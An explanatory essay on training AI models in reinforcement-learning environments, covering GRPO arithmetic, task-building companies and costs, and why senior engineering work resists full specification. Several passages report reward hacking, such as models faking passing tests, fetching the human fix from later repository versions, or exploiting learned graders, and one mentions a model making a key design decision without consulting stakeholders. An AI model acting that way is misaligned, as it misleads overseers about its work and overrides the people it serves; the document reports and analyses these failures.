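# Training AI systems on the tasks we want done, and the difficulty of specifying high-level professional work

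## What training a model on the intended task involves

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants and coding agents, first train a model to predict text, then train it further on tasks that resemble the work they want it to do. A common assumption is that a model trained on the exact task people want done will learn to do it reliably. Researchers and companies disagree about whether this holds for senior software engineering and other skilled professions. Much of the disagreement is about what "the task" is in such work.

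A manager might ask a senior engineer to split a billing system in two without disrupting customers. That request leaves nearly everything open, including which functions go in each half, whether half-processed invoices move or stay, and how long the old and new versions should run side by side. Some of these choices involve trade-offs (a slower migration is safer for customers but takes more engineering time), and the manager may have no view on them until the engineer asks. It may even be best not to split the system at all. If the engineer splits it in the wrong place, the harm might not be visible for a year, until a change in tax rules requires five edits instead of one.

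An engineer might instead be asked to make a failing test pass. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and checks the result. Somebody else has already decided what the software should do. The engineer edits the code, runs the test, and knows within seconds whether the edit worked.

High-level work here means professional work that includes deciding what should be done and judging trade-offs, as well as carrying out a stated instruction. The billing job is high-level work, and fixing the failing test mostly isn't. Other professions have the same contrast. A lawyer might check a contract for a missing clause, or advise a client on whether to sign it.

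### Learning from examples and learning from scores

Developers have two basic ways of training a model on a task. One is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect examples of good work and adjust the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make the model assign higher probability to what the examples contain. For the billing job, an example might be a full record of the files an engineer opened, the commands she ran, and the code she wrote while splitting a similar system.

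Imitation requires examples of work worth copying, but no procedure for scoring work. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that imitation can't go beyond what people are able to demonstrate. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on training a model to reason, notes that solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that led to them. For example, a record of the billing split would show the boundary the engineer chose, but probably not the ones she considered and dropped.

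In reinforcement learning, the model makes complete attempts at the task (called rollouts), a grader scores them, and training strengthens the behaviour found in the high-scoring ones. This requires a way to tell good work from bad, but not demonstrations of how to do the work. The scores, like the examples in imitation, are a training signal, meaning the information used to change the model.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that supply them, and describe the parts of this set-up in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. A training environment is the simulated workplace in which the model acts, including its files, tools and software. A task is one assignment inside an environment, with an instruction and a grader. In their software example, the task specifies a code repository whose tests fail, the environment provides an operating system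 and tools for editing the code, and the grader runs the tests. In an office example, the environment is a copy of a spreadsheet program, the instruction asks for a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Specialised start-ups and the AI companies' own teams both build such tasks.

When a program can score a model's work by checking the result, the score is called a verifiable reward. DeepSeek-AI used verifiable rewards for mathematics, where a program compares the final answer with the known one, and for competition programming, where a program runs the model's code on prepared test cases. When no program can check the result, developers can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a human expert or a judge model (a language model that grades another model's work) apply it. A rubric for the billing job might give a large weight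 to "no customer receives two invoices for the same month" and a smaller one to "the plan includes a way to reverse the migration if it fails".

Developers can also train a grader on human preferences between pairs of answers. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, Verma (2026) says that imitation teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste as scored by a learned judge, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches judgement as scored by a program. The summary is easy to remember, but "judgement" here means producing answers that pass a check. The engineer deciding where to divide the billing system needs judgement in a wider sense, and no such check exists for her decision.

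Every grader leaves some room for reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the work that the score should measure. A model can make a failing test pass without fixing the fault, by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected output. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that looked up later versions of the repository, which already contained the human fix. Their interviewees consistently named resistance to such tricks as the most important quality of a task. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned graders for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. Reward hacking is possible because the training target, meaning what training rewards, can differ from what the people who set up the training want.

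### One update, worked through

It is easiest to see how scores change a model in group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek-AI later used for *DeepSeek-R1*. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose the task is the failing test and the model makes eight attempts. Two pass and score 1, and the other six score 0.

The average score is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around that average, is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. GRPO then gives each attempt $i$ an advantage, its score measured against the rest of its group:

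$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to make the word fragments in the two successful attempts more probable and those in the six failures less probable, in proportion to these numbers. A cap limits the effect of any large change in probability within one update, and a penalty discourages large drift from an earlier copy of the model.

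The positive and negative advantages sum to zero because two times 1.73 equals six times 0.58, apart from rounding. So the update depends only on how the attempts compare with each other. By the same arithmetic, a passing attempt gets a larger advantage when more of the others fail.

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
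| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

Dividing by the standard deviation is a design choice that gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. Nathan Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that this happens because scores on those tasks vary little.

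In this basic form, every part of an attempt receives the same advantage. If a successful attempt included a pointless detour, the update strengthens the detour too, and only comparison across many attempts can correct this. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a grader that scored each step of the reasoning, which worked better than scoring the end result alone. But this requires a way to judge each step, which for the billing job would mean judging each design decision before its consequences are known.

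If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failed attempts at one problem. In four of them, the model used up its whole allowance of text without running any code, and in a fifth it ran out after a single failed call. In the other three, it ran code up to the limit on turns and settled on an algorithm with a flawed design. A human teacher would have given different feedback on these failures, but the grader gave all eight a zero, and a standard training run would have discarded the group.

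The difficulty of a task therefore matters a good deal. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ and makes $n$ attempts, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$. With eight attempts and a success rate of 20%, that is about 83%. *DRIFT* (2026) treats success rates from 20% to 80% as the range in which the signal is reliably available. At a success rate of 2%, eight attempts give a usable group only 15% of the time, and 64 attempts do so about 73% of the time. Several of the practitioners whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

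*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt fails and a model's relative performance across training checkpoints. A weaker model fails every attempt on more problems anyway, so the correlation can't show how much of the lower performance comes from the training signal lost on those problems.

Imitation helps here because it can train a model to the point where it sometimes succeeds. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expect developers to train models on data from human professionals first and then use reinforcement learning.

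Reinforcement learning also requires a very large number of attempts. To train the version of its model that learned by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million scored attempts. Accuracy on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A program can compare millions of answers quickly. Running a software project's tests takes longer, and DeepSeek-AI gave slow evaluation as its reason for not applying the method to software engineering on a large scale. Developers have since made coding a standard part of this training, usually grading attempts with tests. It would not be feasible to score millions of attempts at building a billing system if each system had to be observed for a year.

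### The assumption in three premises

In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei described the general problem well before language models could attempt work of this kind. They observed that machine learning research usually takes a training signal for granted, though in practice something has to supply it. An algorithm can do so for a game of Go. For many other tasks, a person can do the work as an example or judge the machine's attempt. Christiano and Amodei were concerned with tasks too complicated for a person to do or judge as a whole, such as designing a transit system. They proposed building the signal from smaller pieces that people can handle, but had tried this only on five toy problems.

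A month later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that games come with a score, while software engineering and running a business do not, and that users understand the objective of such work only implicitly. They proposed learning the reward from the user's feedback, on the assumption that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. This is clearly true for the failing test, but much less clear for the billing system, because a reviewer has to repeat much of the engineer's reasoning to judge whether the boundary is in the right place.

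With the mechanics in view, the assumption that training on the intended task yields reliable work separates into three premises:

1. Someone can state the task, so that the instruction and the grader together capture what the people asking for the work want.
2. Someone can grade attempts at it, accurately and in sufficient number for training to work.
3. A model that scores well in training will do the work reliably in use.

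Each premise can fail while the others hold. A company might know exactly what it wants from a billing migration but have only a few past migrations to train on. It might have thousands of simulated migrations but a grader that checks invoices and ignores how hard the new code will be to change. Or it might have a good grader and plenty of tasks, but train a model that does well in the simulations and then cuts corners on a real system whose owners can't check its work as closely.

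Rudner and Toner's terms help distinguish these failures. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the proxy the designer builds into the system, and the revealed specification is how the finished system behaves. If the task is badly stated, or the grader misses part of it, training rewards something other than what the designer wants, so the design specification differs from the ideal one. The revealed specification differs from the design specification when the model's behaviour in use doesn't match what training rewarded.

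A further claim is that high-level work may be close to general intelligence. Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it would require, or amount to, general human-level intelligence. If high-level engineering is AI-complete, a developer cannot treat it as one task among many to pick out and train a model on.

Four positions have formed around these points.

- Jobs can be turned into training environments. Erdil and colleagues, whose company Mechanize builds such environments, argue that the poor performance of today's models outside the narrow tasks they trained on is "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem", which richer and more varied environments would solve.
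- High-level work cannot be fully specified, because part of what makes it good lies in the judgement of the people involved and resists being written down in advance.
- The right training task does not ensure reliable work. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), attributes much of current models' misbehaviour to the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks, and is unsure how much of it would remain if they graded those tasks perfectly.
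- High-level work is close to general intelligence, so that a system able to do all of it could do almost any other intellectual work as well.

A person can hold more than one of these views. Erdil and colleagues, the clearest advocates of building environments, also write that fully automating software engineering would require systems that can handle nearly every responsibility a person could at a computer. They conclude that software engineering may be among both the first and the last white-collar jobs to be automated, because some of its tasks are within reach in the near term but the whole profession may not be.

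## The case for turning jobs into training environments

By 2025, coding models did better than most human engineers on narrow coding tasks, yet engineers who used them still had to watch them closely. Erdil and colleagues start from this puzzle and list the models' weaknesses, which are poor reliability, poor performance when they have to keep a lot of text in view, and an ability to act in too few kinds of work. They also grant the sceptics' main point, that today's learning algorithms are much less efficient than the human brain. Models train on more data and computing power than a person uses in a lifetime and still can't do the job. Erdil and colleagues think this is because the models have had the wrong data, while sceptics think the method has reached its limit.

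They argue that software engineering in 2025 was short of data, as language modeling was in 1980. A developer in 1980 with all the computing power needed to train GPT-4 would still have failed, because there was far too little text. The internet later happened to supply enough text to train models that write well.

Erdil and colleagues propose training models to imitate professionals, then using reinforcement learning in environments that contain more of what the job involves than those of 2025, which contained little of it. They ask the reader to imagine learning software engineering without internet access, with a version of the messaging program Slack that has no search function, and without ever working with more than two people at once. They call poor generalisation a data problem because they expect richer and more varied environments to produce models with general skill at taking actions,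 whereas the current ones produce models that fit a few tasks closely.

They also expect such training to produce on-the-job learning, meaning that a model could pick up lasting new skills from its own successes and failures in real use, without a custom grader for each skill. This strengthens their position because, if they are right, nobody has to write down every part of a senior engineer's job. The environments only have to be varied enough to produce a model that can learn the rest.

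### How Mechanize makes a task

Mechanize sells environments to the leading AI labs and does not train models itself, so it gains if the labs believe that environments are what their models lack. That is a good reason to discount its forecasts. Its description of how the work is done is more useful, because Mechanize wrote it for job applicants and devoted much of it to what goes wrong. It compares a task to the take-home assignment an employer gives a candidate. One engineer is responsible for each task from the first idea to the final check, and mostly directs coding agents instead of writing code by hand.

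The engineer first looks for something that current models do badly. Mechanize prefers tasks with several sources of difficulty. In one example, the model must have long exchanges with a simulated stakeholder to track down a subtle display fault on a page. In another, the model's only instruction is to test a recently added feature and report any problems. New employees tend to propose tasks that are too easy, and are told to make their first idea ten times harder.

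The engineer then builds the grader, which usually combines tests with a rubric that a judge model applies. Tests give the same work the same score every time, but they require a very prescriptive instruction, which must state the name a test uses to call the model's code and the form of output it expects. A judge model can accept many different solutions, but might score the same work differently on a second reading.

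For the billing job from the previous section, tests could check that each customer gets one correct invoice a month. The rubric could give credit for finding out what should happen to half-processed invoices before moving them. The environment might include a simulated finance manager who knows the answer and gives it only when asked. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* describes a similar environment, in which a Slack message arrives halfway through the work with a request to change the feature. So an engineer can put some of what the instruction leaves out into the environment and train the model to find it.

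The first version of a grader is rarely good enough. It may score the same work inconsistently, penalise acceptable solutions, or miss important faults. The engineer has models attempt the task, reads what they did, repairs the grader, and repeats. Mechanize reports that most of the effort goes into this stage, partly because each attempt by a current model takes a long time.

Finally, the engineer explains why the models fail, on the basis of many attempts. The explanation has to show that the failures come from the model and not from the task. Mechanize gives examples of both:

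- **Failures it wants.** The model makes a crucial design decision alone, without telling the people it affects, and they would not have approved. Or the model ignores the conventions of the existing code, for example by writing English text directly into the pages of an application that supports several languages.
- **Failures it does not want.** The grader looks for a particular parameter name that the model had no way of knowing. Or the instruction tells the model to push its work to "the main branch", the model makes its own copy of the repository and pushes to the main branch there, and the grader looks only at the original and gives a zero.

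Failing an attempt for an unintended reason does more harm in training than in a benchmark. If one attempt in eight happens to use the parameter name the grader expects, the update reinforces whatever that attempt did, and the model learns about the preferences of the grader's author instead of about engineering.

The failures the engineer wants to see include real lapses of professional judgement, which is the best evidence that this method can cover some high-level work. But the engineer can only grade them by deciding in advance what the stakeholders would have approved. Erdil and colleagues concede that much of the job is harder to grade, including following open-ended requests from customers who have no full technical specification in mind, writing code that stays easy to maintain, and avoiding "trapdoor decisions" during development. Until someone can grade these, they write, nobody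 can know whether a model could work as a fully independent engineer.

### What tasks cost

A typical Mechanize task takes one engineer about a week. The company has around 35 people, including staff who aren't engineers, so it can make at most a couple of thousand such tasks a year.

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though a few especially complex software tasks sold for $20,000. An engineer with a salary above about $100,000 a year costs more than $2,000 a week, so a task made Mechanize's way probably sells near the top of the usual range or above it, unless several laboratories buy it. Two founders of environment companies said independently that customers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use.

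The laboratory then has to pay for the computing power that the model uses to attempt the task. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates this cost at $2,400 per task. The paper assumes that one attempt produces 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and that the laboratory could have sold the same computing time to customers at $15 per million tokens, so each attempt costs $7.50. With 64 attempts per task, one training run costs $480 per task. Laboratories reuse tasks across runs, and five uses bring the total to $2,400.

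For 1,000 tasks the sums are as follows.

| | Per task | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the tasks | $200 to $2,000 | $0.2 million to $2 million |
| Computing power over five uses | $2,400 | $2.4 million |
| Total | $2,600 to $4,400 | $2.6 million to $4.4 million |

At a week each, the same 1,000 tasks would occupy about 20 engineers for a year.

The computing figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Erdil and colleagues take the 64 attempts from the training of DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-AI's report gives 16 attempts per question for the version it trained by reinforcement learning alone. With 16 attempts, the total falls to $600. The 500,000 tokens were Erdil and colleagues' forecast for 2026. With 64 attempts and the 100,000 tokens they were seeing in August 2025, the total was $480.

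They argue that if a laboratory spends $2,400 on computing power for each task, buying $100 tasks to save money makes little sense, because poor tasks waste the computing power. They therefore predicted that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task and would prefer a few carefully made tasks to many cheap ones. The prediction has held up reasonably well for software. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese news report by 许 on a mid-2026 discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts, gives a price above $10,000 for a high-quality software engineering task.

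Paying more doesn't guarantee quality. Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as the main obstacle to growth. One founder said it was fairly easy to find experts but hard to manage them and check their work. A researcher at a smaller laboratory worried about contractors who quietly use language models to write the tasks. Another researcher complained that many companies use AI to generate faulty copies of websites and sell them as environments, and considered many of them useless. Good copies are expensive. SemiAnalysis reported a price of about $20,000 for a simple website, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful replica of a product like Slack. But one such replica can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds only one.

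### From coding to office work

Coding and mathematics came first because both are easy to check. Since then, Barber and Denain write, one of the major areas of growth has been office workflows, such as filing an expense report, updating a customer's record or making slides from a brief. One founder said that laboratories look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable, and that these workflows qualify. There is reason for caution about what this growth means for high-level work, because someone has already decided what the expense report should contain. In that respect it resembles the failing test more than the billing job.

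Some environment companies have since moved towards work that requires more judgement. Halluminate, which simulates financial work, built a benchmark of 88 tasks from anonymised private-equity deals. Practising deal professionals wrote and reviewed the tasks. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes one in which the model had to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The terms of the deal changed along the way, and the model had to find the latest instructions without changing the clauses that were meant to stay. The best of seven frontier models averaged 51% across the benchmark. Models left out required changes, chose the wrong method of analysis, or relied on information that a later message had replaced. Halluminate turns failures like these into training environments.

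Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that four of the five top American laboratories with closed models were paying customers, and that annualised revenue was in the middle eight figures. He also estimated that the company's environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful. This fits how the training works, since a task that a model always solves produces no update. Barber and Denain's interviewees likewise mentioned dropping a task once the model succeeded about 70% of the time. Laboratories therefore have to keep buying harder tasks for the same profession.

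Plato, another start-up, pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs in customer support, accounting, human resources and similar fields. Its graders check both the result and how the model reached it, including whether the model followed the rules. The company says this prevents a model from scoring well by gaming the test. Checking the process closes off some shortcuts, but a model may find ways to game that check too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, also reports that the training-data company micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data to build similar environments.

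Investors and companies are putting money into training environments. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July 2026 from investors who included insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). In the same week Mercor, which used to supply mainly human-labelled data, bought the environment company Deeptune (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Analysts at SemiAnalysis put the major laboratories' data budgets for 2026 above $10 billion. Computing power still costs far more. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to an estimate in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Laboratories are unlikely to keep buying environments that don't improve their models, but they may be paying for higher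 benchmark scores as much as for reliable work.

### Making tasks in large numbers

The argument calls for more training environments than careful work by hand can easily supply. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimates the quantity needed. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model trained on a very large and general body of text, often outperformed models that developers had tuned for a single task. The paper predicts a similar result for reinforcement learning once developers train models across thousands of varied environments.

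They measure the training material by how long people would need to do the same tasks. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, that is 50,000 hours, or roughly six years of continuous work. The reinforcement learning used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, and they suppose that a future run might use $6 \times 10^{26}$, a budget comparable to what laboratories spend on the first stage of training:

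$$6 \text{ years} \times \frac{6 \times 10^{26}}{6 \times 10^{23}} = 6{,}000 \text{ years}$$

The estimate of roughly 10,000 years is only an order of magnitude, because nobody knows how many attempts per task future training runs will use or how often they will repeat each task.

Ten thousand years of continuous work is about 88 million hours. If each task represented 40 hours of human work, a laboratory would need 2.2 million tasks. At Mechanize's pace, making them would take about 44,000 engineers one year. Either the tasks have to become much longer or most of their production has to be automated.

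Researchers have automated building training environments for one kind of task by mining public code. They use pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. These often come with a written issue describing the fault and tests that confirm the repair. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) started from 29.5 million pull requests. A coding agent worked out how to install each project and run its tests. The pipeline then ran the tests before and after the human repair, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. Three judge models also had to agree that the issue was clear enough to act on.

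| Stage | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| All collected | 29,511,758 |
| Include tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also link to a written issue | 805,598 |
| Come from suitable projects | 583,809 |
| Software runs and the repair makes a failing test pass | 41,349 |
| Judge models find the issue clear | 33,049 |
| Same result in three runs | 32,079 |

Only about one pull request in 900 became a task, but that still left 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. Calling a model to install the projects cost about $1,900, or six cents per finished task, though building and testing the software took another 26,400 hours of machine time. Badertdinov and colleagues also released more than 120,000 less thoroughly checked tasks, with problem statements that a model wrote from the pull requests.

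The cheap tasks have the faults that Mechanize's engineers spend their time removing. Some tests pass only if the code uses a name that the issue never mentions, like the parameter name in Mechanize's example. Badertdinov and colleagues used a model to label tasks with such problems, then compared them with apparently clean tasks of similar size and language. Given three tries, Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the clean tasks and 4% of the faulty ones. Since it also failed 66% of the clean tasks, only about a third of its failures on the faulty ones can be attributed to the faults. Developers can use the labels to leave such tasks out, but the researchers did not train a model on the collection, so they could not show how much this would help.

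In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 environments from about 12,800 Python projects, and trained models on it. One agent explored each project, a second wrote the instructions for building it, and a third wrote the script that runs the tests, adding new tests where the originals missed something. A fourth read the results and looked for cheating, such as a script that always reports success. The work took 64 machines about two weeks and cost $891,000, or about $20 per environment.

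Many of the environments were poor training material. In one, the issue asked the software to check a full identifying code, but the test accepted only the first seven characters, so a correct solution failed. In another, the issue named the file and the exact text to change, so there was nothing to work out. Fu and colleagues had a model attempt every environment four times and kept the successful attempts from environments it solved once or twice. This cost another $576,000 and left about 9,000 environments. The whole project cost about $163 per usable environment, not far below the bottom of the price range that Barber and Denain found.

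They then trained two open models to imitate the successful attempts, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The smaller model solved 62.4%, against 50.2% when it trained on an earlier collection by Badertdinov's group. The larger one solved 66.0%, against 63.4%. This supports the claim that more and better environments produce better models, although OpenSWE was both larger and more varied than the earlier collection, so the comparison can't separate quality from quantity. The training and the benchmark also both consist of issues that somebody has already written down and that tests can check, so the results don't show whether the skill carries over to less similar work.

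The scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, with no sign of levelling off. On such a curve, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the total number of steps by the same factor, which suggests steady progress more than a sudden leap. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale*, Ryan Greenblatt considers it unlikely that good training environments will bring a big jump in ability. He discusses the argument that they will, because laboratories have so far scaled up reinforcement learning on very poor ones.

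Mined pull requests also tend to be small. The median task in SWE-rebench V2 changes 34 lines in three files, and the pipeline leaves out systems that need several services or an external database, as most billing systems do. To get longer tasks, Barnett and colleagues propose replication training, in which a model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to build another that behaves identically. Grading is objective because the new program can be checked against the original, and larger programs make longer tasks. They argue that this would train models to read instructions closely, notice their own mistakes, and keep going when a solution merely looks good enough. They admit that thorough tests still take a lot of engineering effort, and that engineers rarely copy existing software exactly.

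Barnett and colleagues doubt that replication training would be the last step. They expect it could produce models that complete very complex projects from precise design specifications but might not be competent at high-level management, or at planning outside narrow areas of software. In the billing job, writing such a specification is most of what the manager asks the engineer to do.

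## The case that high-level work cannot be fully specified

Replication training begins with a precise specification, and some software engineers have long held that producing one is the hardest part of the job. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1987) separated the accidental difficulties of software, such as awkward programming languages, from the essential difficulty of working out the design. Better tools can replace an awkward language, but people must still decide what to build, which Brooks considered the hardest single part of the work. He also argued that even a perfect mathematical proof of correctness shows only that a program meets its specification, which someone still has to get right. Passing a test suite is weaker evidence than a proof, because it doesn't even establish that the program fully meets the specification.

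The argument against training on the intended task rests on two claims. The first is that nobody can write down in advance everything that makes high-level work good. The second is that training a model on such work requires somebody to write it down, in the instruction or in the grader. If both are true, nobody can fully state the task or write a grader that captures it, and the first two premises of the training assumption fail. The first claim has good support, but the second is weaker, and most of the replies attack it.

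### Four reasons the instruction stays incomplete

Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, tried to specify a withdrawal from a cash machine. The customer inserts a card, enters a password, picks an account and an amount, and the machine pays out. This description leaves out the layout of every screen, how to protect stored passwords against fraud by the bank's own staff, the response time, and what should happen after each possible error in the card, the machine, the central computer or the line between them. The bank also wants the code to be fast, easy to modify and cheap to write, and these aims conflict.

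With enough patience, somebody could write out much of this. But there are four further obstacles in high-level work that patience doesn't remove.

Experts know more than they can put into words, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. For example, a person can recognize a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the most important product of programming is the tacit knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that code and documentation are secondary.

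His main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Yet in several major cases they proposed patches that ignored facilities described at length in the documentation and would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. The original programmers spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure.

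Naur said that the first group had a "theory" of the program, a term he borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. They could explain how each part related to the outside world, justify its design, and respond sensibly to a request for a change. Responding well requires seeing that the new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought nobody could state criteria for this kind of resemblance, or for the resemblance between faces, tunes or tastes of wine.

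The story is only one case, and the second group may have read the documentation badly. As for the comparison with faces, computers can now recognise faces although nobody ever wrote down the criteria, because developers trained the computers on examples. So Naur's argument is stronger against putting an expert's knowledge into an instruction than against a model learning it by practice. Some knowledge also goes unwritten for more ordinary reasons. *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice Again*, a paper on software assistants, points out that writing down the reason for a design choice interrupts the work and earns little thanks.

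People discover requirements while building. Brooks wrote that clients usually don't know which questions they need to answer, and that even with an engineer's help they can't specify a modern software product exactly before trying some versions of it. Rich and Waters added that users want a programmer to advise them as well as obey them, for example by telling them when slightly relaxing a requirement would allow a much more efficient program.

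In the billing job, the manager might look at the first trial invoices and realise that customers with several accounts would prefer a single combined one. She had no such preference until she saw the invoices, so she could not have stated it earlier. A grader written before the work began would score the engineer against what the manager wanted at the start. The author of a training environment can script a change of mind halfway through, but only one the author has already thought of.

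Much of the needed context is local to one organisation. Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, list style guides, compliance rules and design patterns that nobody states because the existing code already follows them. They add that a fast-moving project may give up some speed for readable code while another project does the reverse, and that users rarely mention such trade-offs in a prompt. In one of their examples, a user asked for astropy, a software library for astronomers, to support reading a new file format. Developers who add a format conventionally support both reading and writing it, but the models that attempted the task added only reading.

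Alex Gu says in MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) that every company's code base is somewhat different, so a model won't have seen a company's private conventions in training. Of the four obstacles, this seems the easiest to get round. The information exists in the repository, in old messages or in a colleague's head, and a model with access could look it up or ask. Gu and colleagues reported in early 2025 that models rarely asked. Developers can train them to ask more, for example with simulated stakeholders like Mechanize's, but whoever writes each task still has to know the answer.

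Finally, quality includes effects that appear years later. About ten years after the compiler was extended, one of its original developers learned that other programmers had taken it over without the first group's guidance. The original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made that structure useless. Naur pointed out that programmers can usually make a given change in many correct ways, some of which extend the design while others are patches stuck on the side. These all get the same score on a test suite, and when the code is new, only someone who understands the design can tell them apart.

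Rudner and Toner consider slow-moving misspecifications of this kind more worrying for decision-makers than obvious ones, because the slow-moving ones don't show up in test settings. The delay makes training data scarce, but waiting longer would solve only part of the problem, because how well a design ages depends on which changes people later ask for. Two companies with identical billing systems may ask for different changes.

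### Contracts and incentives

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment and trade. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function, the rule that scores a machine's behaviour, to a contract between an employer and a worker. An ideal contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every situation, but real contracts never do. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

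The reasons contracts are incomplete carry over quite directly to training. People can't think of every contingency, and some they can think of aren't worth drafting terms for. A court can't enforce a term that depends on something nobody can verify, just as a grader can't reward a quality it can't detect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should stop treating them as accidents and look for the best incomplete reward.

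Sometimes the parties sign an incomplete contract on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then. Much good engineering works this way, with a short request followed by many conversations. A longer instruction at the start of the billing job could make the result worse if it committed the engineer to choices that nobody yet had the information to make.

A contract that leaves out part of the job can also change how the worker does the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the work. Its opening example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents argue that teachers will spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach what the test covers, and that a fixed salary would be better.

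A small example shows the size of the effect. An engineer has ten hours to divide between behaviour that tests check, $t$, and maintainability, $m$, meaning how easy the code will be to change. The value of the work is

$$V = \sqrt{t} + \sqrt{m}, \qquad t + m = 10$$

Because of the square roots, the first hour on either part adds more value than the tenth. An even split gives the highest possible value, $\sqrt{5} + \sqrt{5} \approx 4.47$. If the employer rewards only $\sqrt{t}$, the engineer spends all ten hours on tested behaviour, and the value falls by 29% to $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. The test results improve, however, because $\sqrt{t}$ rises from 2.24 to 3.16.

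Holmstrom and Milgrom derive how large the bonus on the measured part should be. If the employer can measure that part perfectly and can't measure the other part at all, the best rate is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ is the value of a little more effort on the measured part, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured part. The fraction, which comes from the worker's costs of effort, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. So for each extra unit of measured effort, the employer should pay its value minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces. In the ten-hour example, each measured hour displaces one unmeasured hour, and at the even split an extra hour of either is worth the same, so the best bonus is zero.

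Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result for home repairs. Suppose the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless without any attention to detail. If the builder can shift effort freely between the two, and will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no reward for punctuality. This holds even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. They offer it as an explanation for why home-repair contracts so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time.

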